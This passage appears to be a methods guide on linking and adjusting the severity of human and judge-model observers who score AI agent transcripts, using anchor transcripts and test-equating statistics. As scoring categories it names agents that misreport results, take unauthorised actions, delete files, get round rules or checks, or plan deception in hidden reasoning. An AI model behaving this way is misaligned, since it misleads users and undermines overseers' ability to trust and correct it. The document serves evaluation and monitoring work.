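Myford and Wolfe (2000), in *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, tested which shared recordings link raters best. They used the Test of Spoken English, in which many raters scored recordings of people speaking and any two raters had few recordings in common. In one scoring session, all the raters scored the same six benchmark tapes in addition to their normal workload. Myford and Wolfe then ran the analysis with smaller sets of these tapes and compared the quality of the ratings and the stability of the links.

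Every set of benchmark tapes was enough to put all the raters and examinees on a single scale. Tapes of the highest-scoring speakers, who received 50s and 60s across the test's items, gave the most stable links, and tapes of the lowest-scoring speakers gave the least stable. Links tended to be less stable than those from the highest-scoring tapes when the speakers scored in the 30s and 40s or performed evenly across the items, although the even performances were easier to rate. Tapes of speakers who did well on some items and badly on others were harder to rate but gave fairly stable links. When the raters shared only one tape, the highest-scoring tape worked better than the most even or the most uneven one.

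The speaking-test result for high-scoring performances does not necessarily mean that anchors should show serious misconduct. Serious misconduct gets the highest scores for concern, but a high score in the speaking test means excellent English, which could just as well correspond to excellent conduct. The result may also reflect that fluent speakers give raters more speech to judge, or that scores near the top of the scale have less room to vary, which would make a link stable without making it informative about severity. The finding on uneven performances is easier to apply. A session in which an agent does careful work and then misreports one result is harder to score than plain sabotage, but evaluators should not reject it for that reason.

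Later research found that the choice of level matters less. *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit* (Wind and Jones, 2018) found that estimates for examinees and tasks changed little when the linking set came from a different part of the scale. Estimates for raters were also quite robust, though more sensitive to a smaller linking set. A second study by Wind and Jones, *Exploring the Influence of Range Restrictions on Connectivity in Sparse Assessment Networks* (2018), simulated principals' ratings of teachers and found that a mismatch in range between anchor and ordinary ratings had no systematic effect on precision. However, a precise offset can still be wrong for an observer's ordinary transcripts.

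That kind of error is likely because serious misconduct is rare. Suppose 2% of coding sessions score 8 or more, and B is no harsher than A on these because both observers' scores are close to the top of the scale, but is 1.0 points harsher on all the others. B's average severity in coding is then 0.98. If ten of the 25 anchors showed serious misconduct, the offset would be only 0.6, and the adjusted gap between coding and customer service would be 0.9 instead of 0.52. Evaluators who want to compare rates of serious misconduct do need many such anchors, but should analyse them separately.

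Extreme anchors are also a problem in benchmarks that compare AI models in pairs, where an "anchor" is a model whose answers a judge compares with those of every other model. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models in this role. The strongest, o3, beat all the others on about 500 of 750 prompts, and those comparisons gave no information about how the others ranked. With one of the judges, the ranking based on o3 had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranking from all possible pairings, compared with 0.96 for a mid-ranked model. Similarly, if every observer gives an anchor transcript the same extreme score, it shows only that they agree on extreme cases, not how strict they are relative to one another.

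### A reference set for hate speech

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has an anchor set that can be used to link new observers at any time. The corpus contains 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 people rated on ten questions. Most comments have only a few ratings, but a reference set of 70 has more than 200 each and was the foundation of the original scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol gave these 70 comments to nine language models. They fixed the comments' positions and the difficulty of the questions at the values from the human ratings, so the models' ratings served mainly to estimate how severe each model was. They later placed 33 models on the human scale in the same way, without new human ratings.

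The corpus's designers began by describing the whole range of what they wanted to measure, from supportive speech through insults and dehumanisation to calls for genocide. This range matters for linking because a comparison restricted to insults can miss differences in how models and people judge more severe speech. On a larger set of 5,990 comments, Sachdeva and Boudol found that the models' answers to the questions about respect, attacks and insults were spaced much as people's were, but that the models needed much stronger evidence before they answered yes to the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

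Evaluators of AI agents can copy this set's range and reuse more easily than its 200 ratings per item. If reading a transcript took half an hour, 200 ratings for each of 70 transcripts would take 7,000 hours. That many ratings help establish a human standard, but estimating the offset between A and B requires only the scores that A and B gave.

### Twenty-five anchors for customer service and coding

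The table shows one possible set of anchor transcripts for observers A and B, chosen from 80 candidates. Each number is the typical score that pilot scorers gave one transcript, on the scale from 0 to 10 for concerning conduct. For simplicity, the pilot scorers are exactly as severe as A.

| Type of conduct | Customer service | Coding | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, little or nothing wrong | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 6 |
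| False or misleading report of work done | 3, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 7 | 6 |
| Action the user did not authorise | 3, 4, 7 | 4, 5, 8 | 6 |
| Getting round a rule or check | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 6, 9 | 7 |
| **Average score** | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 overall |

The averages are close to those of the settings themselves, 4.0 for customer service and 4.5 for coding on A's scale. The evaluator does not know these figures in advance but can estimate them from the pilot scores of the randomly drawn candidates. Fifteen of the anchors score between 3 and 6, which leaves room to disagree in both directions. If the evaluators plan to investigate every session that scores 5 or more, the eight anchors with scores of 4 and 5 are the borderline cases. Only one anchor, the coding session with a score of 8, shows an agent deleting files, so B's extra harshness about deletions can have little effect on the offset.

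The evaluator keeps ten of the remaining candidates in reserve, with at least two for each type of conduct, so that an anchor can be replaced by one of the same type and a similar level. With ten settings instead of two, 25 anchors would allow only two or three per setting. The evaluator could still cover every type and level across the whole set, but not within each setting.

### Real, edited and invented transcripts

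Real transcripts make the most realistic anchors, but they often contain customers' personal details or a company's code. Baldwin and colleagues note that a testing programme may need test-takers' written permission before it uses their responses to train raters. An AI company may similarly lack the right to show its customers' sessions to outside observers.

Editing removes much of this difficulty, but it can change the conduct. If an editor replaces an order number in the agent's message but not in the tool's output, an honest report becomes a false one. Removing the AI system's name also may not hide its identity. When UK AISI analysed sessions from nine anonymised models, one used idiomatic or emotional language in about 30% of its messages, far more than the others. An observer who knew that model could probably recognise it.

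Invented transcripts raise few confidentiality concerns, and their writers can place them near the boundary between two scores, as V-Dem does with its vignettes. But they are likely to be shorter and tidier than real sessions, with misconduct that is easier to spot, so strict and lenient observers may agree more than they would in ordinary work. A better source of rare misconduct is a session in which a real AI system works on an artificial task, with made-up customers or a test repository. The agent's mistakes and detours are real, but there are no customer data to protect.

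A judge model's training data may include public transcripts and even their scores. The hate-speech comments and their ratings are publicly available, for instance, so a model could have learned how people rated them without learning to rate new comments the same way. Unpublished sessions recorded after the judge's training cutoff are the safest choice. Invented transcripts avoid this problem only if nobody has published them.

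For most purposes, an evaluator should use edited real transcripts, and add transcripts from artificial tasks for conduct too rare or too sensitive to obtain otherwise. Fully invented transcripts are best kept for borderline cases that neither source provides.

### What each anchor must show

UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* lists the usual contents of a transcript as the initial task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the outputs from those tools. The transcripts in the institute's fuller case study of 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks also contain a system message describing the agent's role and, for some models, hidden reasoning.

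If an anchor leaves out part of this record, observers may be unable to judge the agent's conduct. For one model in the case study, more than three quarters of the commentary messages were empty, so a version with only the commentary would show almost nothing. Another model gave up on a task, saying it lacked access to the necessary program files. An observer can check this claim only against the tool outputs. Whenever the agent failed to use a tool, the software also inserted a message telling it to continue. Observers who do not know this might think a user was urging the agent on.

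The anchors should leave out hidden reasoning if neither observer sees it in ordinary work, because a written plan to deceive could make an otherwise ambiguous action look much worse. If only one observer normally sees it, the anchors should still show both observers the same material, but that observer may score more or less severely in ordinary work than on anchors without reasoning.

Length is the hardest feature to preserve. Most transcripts in the case study had between 100 and 800 messages, and many exceeded 10,000 words. Reading 25 transcripts of 10,000 words each would take about 17 hours at 250 words a minute. Choosing only short sessions would save time but distort the sample, since those with fewer than 100 messages were mostly successful attempts. Some conduct also appears late in a session. Several models worked on a task at first but later stopped trying, and their long messages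 of resignation became more frequent over the session.

A reasonable compromise is to keep some long sessions whole and shorten others. A shortened anchor should keep the instructions, any permission the user gave, the full passage containing the conduct, and anything the agent later told the user about it. The editor should mark each cut and state how many messages are missing, but should not summarise them, because a summary would give observers the editor's view of what mattered. Every observer should receive the same version.

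### The scoring protocol

All observers should answer the same question with the same rubric and, if there are several criteria, score each one separately. Baldwin and colleagues recommend training scorers on practice responses and giving them feedback on their accuracy. Evaluators can use other transcripts for this training, but they must keep the anchors out of it and give observers no feedback on the anchors until scoring ends. Testing programmes often hide responses with known scores in the ordinary workload and retrain scorers who deviate from those scores. If an evaluator retrained B this way halfway through, B's severity would change, and B's earlier scores would no longer be comparable with the later ones.

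The anchors should look like ordinary transcripts. Moses warns that test-takers who can identify a separate anchor section may not try as hard on it, which would almost certainly bias the link. In the Swedish admissions test, everyone answers five 40-question parts without knowing which parts count. Evaluators can similarly mix the 25 anchors, unmarked and in the usual format, into each observer's 200 ordinary transcripts, so that one transcript in nine is an anchor.

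This disguise is incomplete when the settings differ, because B will notice 12 customer-service sessions among the coding ones. The evaluator can tell all observers at the start that their work will include some sessions from other settings, without revealing which transcripts are anchors or how they will affect the results. Adding a few non-anchor sessions from other settings would improve the disguise but require more scoring. If the observer is a judge model, the evaluator should write one prompt that suits both settings before any scoring begins, and use it for both anchors and ordinary transcripts. A prompt that mentions only coding may confuse the model on customer-service anchors, while a special prompt for the anchors would in effect create a different observer.

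Each observer should receive the transcripts in a different random order, with the anchors spread over the whole scoring period. Baldwin and colleagues explain that scorers tend to compare a response with those just before it, so an average essay may get too low a score after several excellent ones. The same effect could make a mild case of misconduct look harmless after three serious ones. A judge model should score each transcript in a new session, with no memory of the previous ones.

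Observers must work independently and should not see one another's scores. The evaluator uses anchors to measure disagreements between observers, so the original scores should stand, even if an observer later has second thoughts. In ordinary test scoring, by contrast, a third person often settles large disagreements. If a transcript lacks information that observers need, they should be able to report that instead of guessing.

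The evaluator should store the final scores with the versions of the rubric, the prompt and any judge model before the observers discuss the anchors. Discussing them may help the observers understand why they differ, but it may also bring their standards closer together, so the offset describes the scores they gave before the discussion. For any later round of scoring, the evaluator should replace the discussed anchors with transcripts from the reserve.

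## Deciding how many anchor transcripts are needed

The offset of 1.0 between A and B comes from 25 anchors, and a different 25 would have given a somewhat different figure. B may score one transcript three points higher than A does and the next a point lower. The more these *paired differences* vary, the less precise the offset is:

standard error of the offset = standard deviation of the paired differences / √(number of anchors)

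With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the earlier comparison of designs, the standard error is 0.30 with 25 anchors and 0.15 with 100, so halving the error takes four times as many anchors.

The error would be much larger if A and B scored different transcripts, because one observer might get a worse sample. If each observer's scores have a standard deviation of 2.0, and A and B each score a separate random sample of 25 transcripts from the same pool, the standard error of the difference would be 2.0 × √(2/25) = 0.57.

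Moses explains that standard errors in test equating usually measure how much the results depend on who happened to take the test, with the questions held fixed. With only one or two observers per setting, the uncertainty that matters here comes from which transcripts became anchors. *Linking of Rasch-Scaled Tests* (Fischer, Rohm and colleagues, 2021) calls the corresponding uncertainty in testing *link error*.

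### The error in the adjusted gap

The adjusted gap of 0.5 between coding and customer service also depends on which ordinary transcripts the observers happened to score. If scores within each setting have a standard deviation of 2.0, the average of 200 transcripts has a standard error of 0.14, and the difference between two such averages has one of 0.20. The squares of the two errors add:

√(0.20² + 0.30²) = 0.36

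The 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error, so the true gap could plausibly lie between −0.2 and 1.2. With 100 anchors, the standard error falls to 0.25 and the range narrows to between 0.0 and 1.0.

| Anchors | Standard error of the offset | Adjusted gap, 200 ordinary transcripts per setting | Adjusted gap, 2,000 per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
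| 25 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

With 25 anchors, no number of ordinary transcripts can bring the error below 0.30. Increasing the ordinary transcripts from 200 to 2,000 per setting takes 3,600 extra scores and lowers the error only from 0.36 to 0.31. Keeping 200 per setting and increasing the anchors from 25 to 100 takes 150 extra scores and lowers the error from 0.36 to 0.25.

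If each observer has time for 225 transcripts in total, the error is smallest, at 0.29, when about 78 of them are anchors. Evaluators may still want fewer, because anchors take work to prepare and observers find rare misconduct by reading ordinary transcripts.

An evaluator can also choose the number of anchors based on the smallest gap that would affect a decision. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true gap from zero at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error must be no more than the gap divided by 2.8. For a gap of 1.0, that takes 26 anchors with 200 ordinary transcripts per setting. For a gap of 0.5, the standard error must be no more than 0.18, which is impossible with any number of anchors because the ordinary transcripts alone contribute 0.20. With 500 ordinary transcripts per setting, about 140 anchors would be enough to detect a gap of 0.5.

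These calculations need the standard deviation of the paired differences. The pilot scores provide a first estimate, and the observers' own scores will later provide a better one. Even with 25 anchors, the estimate is typically off by about 14%, so the evaluator should plan for a few more anchors than the formula requires.

### Yes-or-no flags

In some evaluations, observers judge only whether a transcript contains misconduct. Each paired difference is then 1 if only B flags the anchor, −1 if only A does, and 0 if they agree. The error therefore depends mainly on how often the observers disagree.

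Suppose B flags 15% of anchors that A does not, and A flags 5% that B does not. They disagree on 20% of anchors, and the offset between their flag rates is 10 percentage points. The variance of the paired differences is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. With 25 anchors, the standard error of the offset is √(0.19/25) = 0.087, or about 9 points; with 100, it is about 4 points. With 25 anchors, the offset depends on about five disagreements, and one extra flag from B would change it by 4 points. An offset of 10 points is twice its standard error with 76 anchors.

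The adjusted gap is even less certain. If A flags 20% of 200 customer-service transcripts and B flags 35% of 200 coding transcripts, the raw gap is 15 points and the adjusted gap is 5. The standard error of the adjusted gap is about 10 points with 25 anchors and 6 with 100, so neither set is large enough to establish that the system behaves worse in coding. Evaluators should collect graded scores as well as flags where they can, since a flag does not record how serious the observer found the case.

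### How much extra anchors helped 12 judge models

*LLM Judges as Raters* provides a test on real scores. Its author, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli, gave 2,377 student essays to 12 judge models from four providers. Of these essays, 977 were in Portuguese, with scores from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 were in English. Each judge scored every essay three times, except one that became unavailable before scoring the English set. On the Portuguese essays, the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it.

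Sunkavalli then used 10, 30 or 100 of the Portuguese essays as anchors. He estimated each judge's average difference from the human scores on the anchors, subtracted this difference from the judge's scores on 400 other essays, and measured how far the corrected scores still were from the human scores. He repeated this exploratory test with 200 random divisions of the essays.

| Anchors | Typical error for one essay, in points | Standard error of the offset, in points |
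|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | No offset estimated |
| 10 | 167 | 51 |
| 30 | 162 | 29 |
| 100 | 160 | 16 |

The middle column gives the published results, averaged over the judges. For correcting the score of a single essay, 10 anchors are nearly as good as 100. Even with a perfect estimate of its severity, a judge's score would differ from the human score by about 160 points, because judges and people disagree about which essays are better. The last column gives the error in the offset, calculated as 160/√n. Combining those errors with the remaining 160 points gives predicted totals of 168, 163 and 161, almost exactly what Sunkavalli measured.

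The last column matters more for comparing settings. Disagreements about individual transcripts largely cancel out in an average of 200, but an error in the offset moves all 200 scores in the same direction. Going from 10 anchors to 100 cuts that error by two thirds but hardly changes the error for one essay.

The study also indicates how large paired differences can be. A standard deviation of 160 points would be 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, close to the 1.5 assumed for A and B. Successive models from the same provider agreed more closely, with standard deviations between 47 and 104 points. Re-scoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect the four larger changes in severity between such models (45 points or more), but detecting the smallest change (19 points) required about 100 essays. Observers may disagree more or less about agent transcripts than about essays, so a pilot is still needed.

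### Why repeated scores do not replace anchors

Scoring one anchor many times averages out only the error from a judge model's inconsistency. Two judges may also differ on a particular transcript in the same way every time they score it, and repeated scoring doesn't remove that difference.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the variance from lasting disagreements between judges about particular essays was 3,471, and the variance from inconsistency was 1,877. If two judges each score *n* anchors *r* times, the standard error of their offset is roughly

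√(2 × (3,471 + 1,877/r) / n)

One anchor scored once gives a standard error of 103 points. Scoring it 25 times reduces this to 84, and more repeats cannot bring it below 83. Scoring 25 different anchors once each takes the same number of scores but gives a standard error of 21.

Scoring anchors more than once is worthwhile when good anchors are scarce and scores are easy to get. Scoring each of 25 anchors three times lowers the standard error from 21 points to 18, whereas scoring 75 anchors once would lower it to 12. Repeats help even less with some judges. Sunkavalli used a setting that adds randomness to a model's answers, and without it one judge gave the same score every time. Repeats also work poorly with human judges, who may remember their first scores.

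### When adjusting makes the comparison worse

Without adjustment, the gap between settings is wrong by the whole difference in the observers' severity. After adjustment, it is wrong by the error in the estimate of that difference. Adjusting therefore helps on average only if the true offset is larger than its standard error, which means that

number of anchors > (standard deviation of paired differences / true offset)²

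With a standard deviation of 1.5, the break-even point is between two and three anchors for a true offset of 1.0. It is nine anchors for an offset of 0.5, 25 for 0.3 and 225 for 0.1. With fewer anchors than this, the raw gap is usually closer to the truth. (The error from sampling ordinary transcripts is the same either way.)

The number of anchors needed varied widely among the 12 judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 189 points too low on average, so even a single anchor would usually have improved its scores. Nova 2 Lite scored them only 23 points too low, and its differences from the human scores had a standard deviation of about 163 points. It would have needed about 50 anchors to bring the typical error in the adjustment down to 23 points. With 10 anchors, that error would have been 52 points, more than twice the error the adjustment was meant to remove.

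Trained people's average scores may be even closer. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by only about 1% of the scale. Between A and B, that would be 0.1 points, and adjusting for it with 25 anchors would add more error than it removed. Evaluators whose observers have trained together and work under close supervision may do better to leave their scores unadjusted. This is much less likely to be true of separate organisations or different judge models.

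In practice the true offset is unknown, and the estimate tends to be larger in size than the true offset because it includes chance error. On average, the square of the estimate is too large by the square of the standard error. A rough rule that allows for this is to adjust when the estimated offset is more than 1.4 times its standard error. With 25 anchors, the threshold is 0.42, and the offset of 1.0 between A and B is well above it.

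The threshold is lower than in a conventional significance test, which requires an offset of about two standard errors. An offset of 0.5 from 25 anchors is not statistically significant, but it is a better guess than zero. Moses describes a related check in the SAT and Advanced Placement exams, where analysts tested whether equating editions that ordered the questions differently changed scores by more than sampling error could explain.

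### Shrinking the offset towards zero

Evaluators can also make a partial adjustment, which avoids the abrupt change at a threshold. They multiply the estimated offset by a number between 0 and 1:

T² / (T² + standard error²)

Here T is the typical size of true offsets between observers of this kind. The multiplier gets closer to 1 as the estimate gets more precise. The table compares the typical errors of the three approaches, again leaving out the error from sampling ordinary transcripts.

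| Typical true offset (T) | No adjustment | Full adjustment, 5 anchors | Partial adjustment, 5 anchors | Full adjustment, 25 anchors | Partial adjustment, 25 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 1.4 | 1.40 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

If T is right, a partial adjustment is never worse on average than a full adjustment or none. It helps most when the typical offset is about as large as its standard error. When observers differ greatly and there are 25 anchors, it is almost the same as a full adjustment. For A and B, a T of 1.4 would reduce the offset from 1.0 to 0.96 and raise the adjusted gap from 0.50 to 0.54.

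T is hard to know. With ten observers, the evaluator can estimate it from how much their offsets vary, after subtracting the variation expected from chance. With two, the evaluator has to estimate it from earlier rounds or similar evaluations. If the evaluator assumed a T of 0.3 for A and B, their offset would shrink to 0.5 and the adjusted gap would double to 1.0. But an estimated offset of 1.0 would be surprising if offsets were typically 0.3, so the evaluator should question the assumption before using it.

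Partial adjustment also attributes some of an unusually harsh observer's harshness to chance and leaves that part in the comparison. Evaluators should therefore report the full offset and its standard error alongside the reduced offset. Statistical models of severity, such as V-Dem's, can reduce the offset automatically through their starting assumptions.

### Testing the rules of thumb

The best-known rule in testing is that an anchor should have at least 20 questions or 20% of the test's questions. Moses traces this rule to Angoff's *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (1971). With 20 anchor transcripts, the offset between A and B would have a standard error of 0.34, which is precise enough to detect a large difference in severity.

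The 20% guideline is a poor guide for transcripts because the precision of the offset depends on the number of anchors, whatever share of the workload they make up. An observer with 20 ordinary transcripts would need only four anchors, giving the offset a standard error of 0.75, while one with 2,000 would need 400. A percentage makes more sense in testing, where a longer test often covers more topics and the anchor has to represent them all, but 2,000 coding sessions need not be more varied than 200.

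Fischer and colleagues tested the 20% rule for short tests. They simulated students taking four tests of 25 questions as they grew older, with 3, 5, 7 or 9 questions shared between one test and the next. When the data fitted the statistical model, the number of shared questions had little effect on the average error in one direction. The researchers then let some questions distinguish strong students from weak ones more sharply than others, which the model did not allow for. The estimates of average ability became less accurate, and were consistently too low except with nine shared questions, or 36% of the test. The errors were modest, nearly always under 5%, but Fischer and colleagues concluded that a test with moderate misfit needs more than 20%. (They recommend seven questions, which they give as 36%, although seven out of 25 is 28%.)

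B's extra harshness about deleted files is a similar misfit between observers. More anchors help because they make the offset depend less on which types of conduct happen to be in the set.

*Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* (Uto, 2020) reports much smaller numbers. Uto simulated a new performance test linked to an earlier one by raters and tasks that appeared in both. He counted a link as accurate if the errors were no larger than normal for two tests that needed no linking. The table shows roughly how many common raters and tasks an accurate link required.

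| Situation | Common raters and tasks needed |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 examinees, every rater scores everything, groups of similar ability | 1 rater and 1 task |
| The same, with a larger difference in ability | 2 raters and 2 tasks |
| 100 examinees, two of ten raters score each performance | 6 in total |
| 1,000 examinees, four of 20 raters score each performance | 10 in total |
| 1,000 examinees, two of 20 raters score each performance | 12 in total |

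Linacre recommended at least five common raters and five common tasks but, according to Uto, gave no basis for the figure. Uto's results suggest that five of each is more than small tests need and can be too few for large ones. When about half the common raters and tasks changed slightly between tests, accurate linking required one or two more of them.

These figures do not mean that one or two anchor transcripts are enough. A common rater in the simulation could supply up to 1,000 scores, by scoring 100 people on each of ten tasks, whereas an anchor transcript supplies only one score per observer. The effect of missing scores does still apply. In an evaluation with ten separate observers, each ordinary transcript gets only one of ten possible scores, so 90% are missing, as in the last row of the table.

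Wind and Jones varied the number of performances that linked each rater to the others. Yeates, McCray and colleagues report in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* (2022) that estimates based on three, six or eight linking performances had correlations of 0.99 to 1.0. But high correlations do not rule out a uniform error in one setting's scores, and the rater estimates, which matter most here, were more sensitive than the other estimates to having fewer linking performances.

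Yeates and colleagues studied a real examination with a design close to common anchors. Eight separate groups of examiners assessed 113 medical students at 12 practical stations. Between students or after the exam, 73 of the examiners also scored four videos each of students at their own station. The researchers used these scores to adjust for differences between the groups, then repeated the analysis with some of the videos removed.

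Adjustments based on three videos per examiner had a median correlation of 0.93 with those based on all four. The correlation fell to 0.85 with two videos and 0.52 with one. These correlations overstate the reliability of the smaller sets, because the full set included the same videos. Adjustments based on two videos had a median correlation of only 0.58 with those based on the other two. Each group contributed about 18 scores to each two-video analysis, so a similar number of anchor scores may give an unstable adjustment even when every observer is connected.

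The results depended on which videos remained as well as how many. Adjustments based on one video correlated at 0.91 with those from the full set, while adjustments based on another correlated at only 0.36. Losing examiners mattered less at first, with the median correlation still at 0.95 when the share of examiners who scored videos fell from 76% to 60%. At 50%, the median dropped to 0.78, and one of the five combinations tested gave 0.29.

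A guideline from Winsteps calls for 30 observations of each element, such as a rater or an examinee, and at least ten in each category of the rating scale. Each observer could meet the first requirement by scoring 30 anchors, but each anchor would need scores from 30 observers. Having fewer observers matters less for estimating an offset, which does not require a precise score for any single anchor.

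For two observers with about 200 ordinary transcripts each, 25 anchors is a reasonable minimum if only gaps of a point or more matter. Flags and smaller gaps call for 50 to 100, plus a few extra in case some are unusable. Beyond about 100, the ordinary transcripts contribute more error than the anchors do. Adding anchors also cannot correct for an observer that scores more harshly in its own setting than on the anchors, so further effort is usually better spent having observers score some of one another's ordinary transcripts.

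## Estimating each observer's severity and adjusting the scores

Once every observer has scored the anchors, the analyst uses those scores to estimate each observer's severity and adjust their scores on the ordinary transcripts. The simplest method is to subtract the offset, as with A and B. More elaborate methods allow for observers who use the scale differently, but they need more anchors. Correcting yes-or-no flags also requires someone to establish the correct answer for each anchor.

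### Whose scale to use

When observer A is the reference, the adjusted scores estimate only the scores A would have given, and the analyst can easily check them by having A score a few coding transcripts. But the evaluation then depends on one observer's scoring habits. If A leaves, or a provider withdraws the model behind it, the analyst can compare new observers only with A's stored scores.

Using the average of all the observers as the reference makes the adjusted scores depend less on any one observer's quirks. Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, does this by setting the average severity of 18 language examination raters to zero. But the reference can shift when the panel changes. If an eleventh observer joins ten others and is 2.2 points harsher than their average, the new average is 0.2 points harsher, and every setting's adjusted score rises by 0.2 although no transcript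 has changed. The analyst can avoid this by keeping the original ten as the reference.

Scores agreed by experts allow the stronger claim that an observer is harsher than the expert standard. They also give meaning to thresholds such as "investigate every session that scores 5 or more". However, expert scores take more work and may themselves be poor. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, each Portuguese essay came with one set of human scores and no record of who gave them. Two trained people scored each English essay, and their scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.77.

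Observers on a common scale can still all be wrong. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) notes that raters can agree on a biased assessment. If A and B both overlook a falsified log, both may score that anchor 1. The offset will be zero and the adjusted scores will agree, but both will be wrong. Similarly, in *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol found that nine models agreed well with one another on a question about violence (0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the statistical thresholds between the five possible answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably mean a more violent comment.

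Correlation with human scores does not reveal severity either. Sunkavalli's 12 judges all had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores, but the most lenient and the most severe were 219 points apart on average.

### Offset and linear equating

Test designers call the subtraction of an offset *mean equating*:

adjusted score = B's score − (B's anchor average − A's anchor average)

A score of 9 from B becomes 9 − (5.2 − 4.2) = 8.0. The method assumes that B is harsher by the same amount everywhere on the scale. It also turns a 0 from B into −1, which looks odd but doesn't distort the average. Resetting such scores to zero would make the setting's average too high.

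*Linear equating* also allows for a difference in spread. Suppose A's anchor scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 and B's have one of 2.5. The formula, in the form Albano gives, is

adjusted score = A's average + (A's standard deviation / B's standard deviation) × (B's score − B's average)

The same 9 becomes 4.2 + (2.0/2.5) × (9 − 5.2) = 7.24. One point on B's scale equals 0.8 points on A's, so the formula subtracts more from B's higher scores. It lowers a 9 by 1.76 and a 5.2 by 1.0, but barely changes a 0.

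The two methods differ much less for the setting averages. B's coding average of 5.5 is close to B's anchor average of 5.2, so linear equating converts it to 4.44, compared with 4.5 from the offset. But with linear equating, the gap between settings depends on the choice of reference. It is 0.44 on A's scale and 0.55 on B's, because B's points are smaller. Anyone reporting results from linear equating therefore has to state whose scale they used.

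Twenty-five anchors give only a rough estimate of the ratio of standard deviations. In the running example, the standard deviation of the paired differences is 1.5, which implies that A's and B's anchor scores correlate at 0.8. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the true ratio could plausibly be from 0.63 to 1.02, so B's wider spread may be due to chance. The converted 9 has a standard error of 0.44 with linear equating and 0.30 with the offset. With so few anchors, the offset is normally the better choice for averages, with linear equating reported as a check.

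Regression, rather than either of these methods, gives the best prediction of A's score for a single transcript. It multiplies the slope of 0.8 by the correlation of 0.8, which turns the 9 into 6.6. The prediction is lower because a very high score from B often reflects something about that transcript that A would not have found as bad. But regression is unsuitable for comparing settings, because it pulls every average towards the anchor average even though disagreements about individual transcripts largely cancel out over 200 of them. It also fails a standard requirement of equating, which Albano calls symmetry: converting a score from B's scale to A's and back should return the original score.

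### Equipercentile equating and curves

*Equipercentile equating* drops the assumption of a straight line and matches ranks instead:

adjusted score = the score with the same percentile rank among A's anchor scores as B's score has among B's

If B's second-highest anchor score is 9 and A's is 7, a 9 from B becomes a 7. The method can fit any pattern of differences between observers, even if they agree about good and terrible conduct but differ about everything in between. However, a couple of anchors may determine the conversion at the top of the scale, and a different set could easily have turned the 9 into an 8. As Albano explains, the method is more prone to sampling error because it estimates a separate value for every point on the scale. Analysts usually smooth the scores or the resulting curve to remove bumps caused by chance.

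Albano also describes a compromise, *circle-arc equating*, which draws an arc through three points. For A and B, these could be the bottom of both scales, the two anchor averages, and the top of both scales. The arc turns a 9 from B into 8.6 and leaves 0 and 10 unchanged. This is sensible if both observers give spotless sessions 0 and the worst possible sessions 10, which the method assumes but does not test.

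The same score of 9 becomes 8.6, 8.0, 7.24 or 7, depending on the method. For decisions about individual transcripts near the top of the scale, the choice of method can matter as much as whether to adjust at all.

### A comparison on student essays

Sunkavalli also used the Portuguese essays to compare the offset with two other adjustments, each based on 100 anchors. The middle column of the table shows the typical difference from the human score, averaged over the judges. The other two columns are for one severe judge, Nova Lite, and a pass mark of 600. They give the percentage of all essays that passed by the human score but failed by the judge's, and the reverse.

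| Adjustment | Wrongly failed | Typical error, in points | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 191 | 1% |
| Offset | 10% | 160 | 16% |
| Linear | 10% | 154 | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 14% | 178 | 14% |

Subtracting the offset removed most of the wrongful fails but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. Nova Lite still put 26% of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the study is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted, even after adjustment. An AI evaluator who wants to investigate every session above some score should expect the same difficulty, because adjusting for severity does not make an observer better at telling which sessions are worse.

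Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for equipercentile equating to overfitting, meaning that the curve followed accidents in the 100 anchors. Much of it may have a simpler cause. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' average correlation with them was about 0.515. Any method that gives a judge's scores the same spread as the human scores should then leave a typical error of about

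180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)) = 177

even with unlimited anchors. Regression should leave about

180 × √(1 − 0.515²) = 154

These figures match the published errors for the equipercentile and linear methods almost exactly, so the study's "linear equating" was probably closer to regression than to the formula above. If so, the linear method's small advantage over the offset applies to predicting single scores and is no reason to prefer linear equating for comparing settings. Sunkavalli also notes that the data are not enough to establish a difference between the offset and linear methods.

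### Shift and stretch among political experts

*A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions* (De la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) applied a linear adjustment to the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, a large survey in which political scientists place a country's parties on an economic scale from 0 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). In recent rounds, they also placed three imaginary parties, which serve as common anchors. One favours redistribution and regulation, another favours welfare within a market economy, and the third wants small government and low taxes.

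Of 735 experts, 53 did not place the imaginary parties, 8 put them in the wrong order and 8 placed too few parties. That left 666 experts, who placed 434 real parties in 48 countries. The model is

placement = shift + stretch × true position + error

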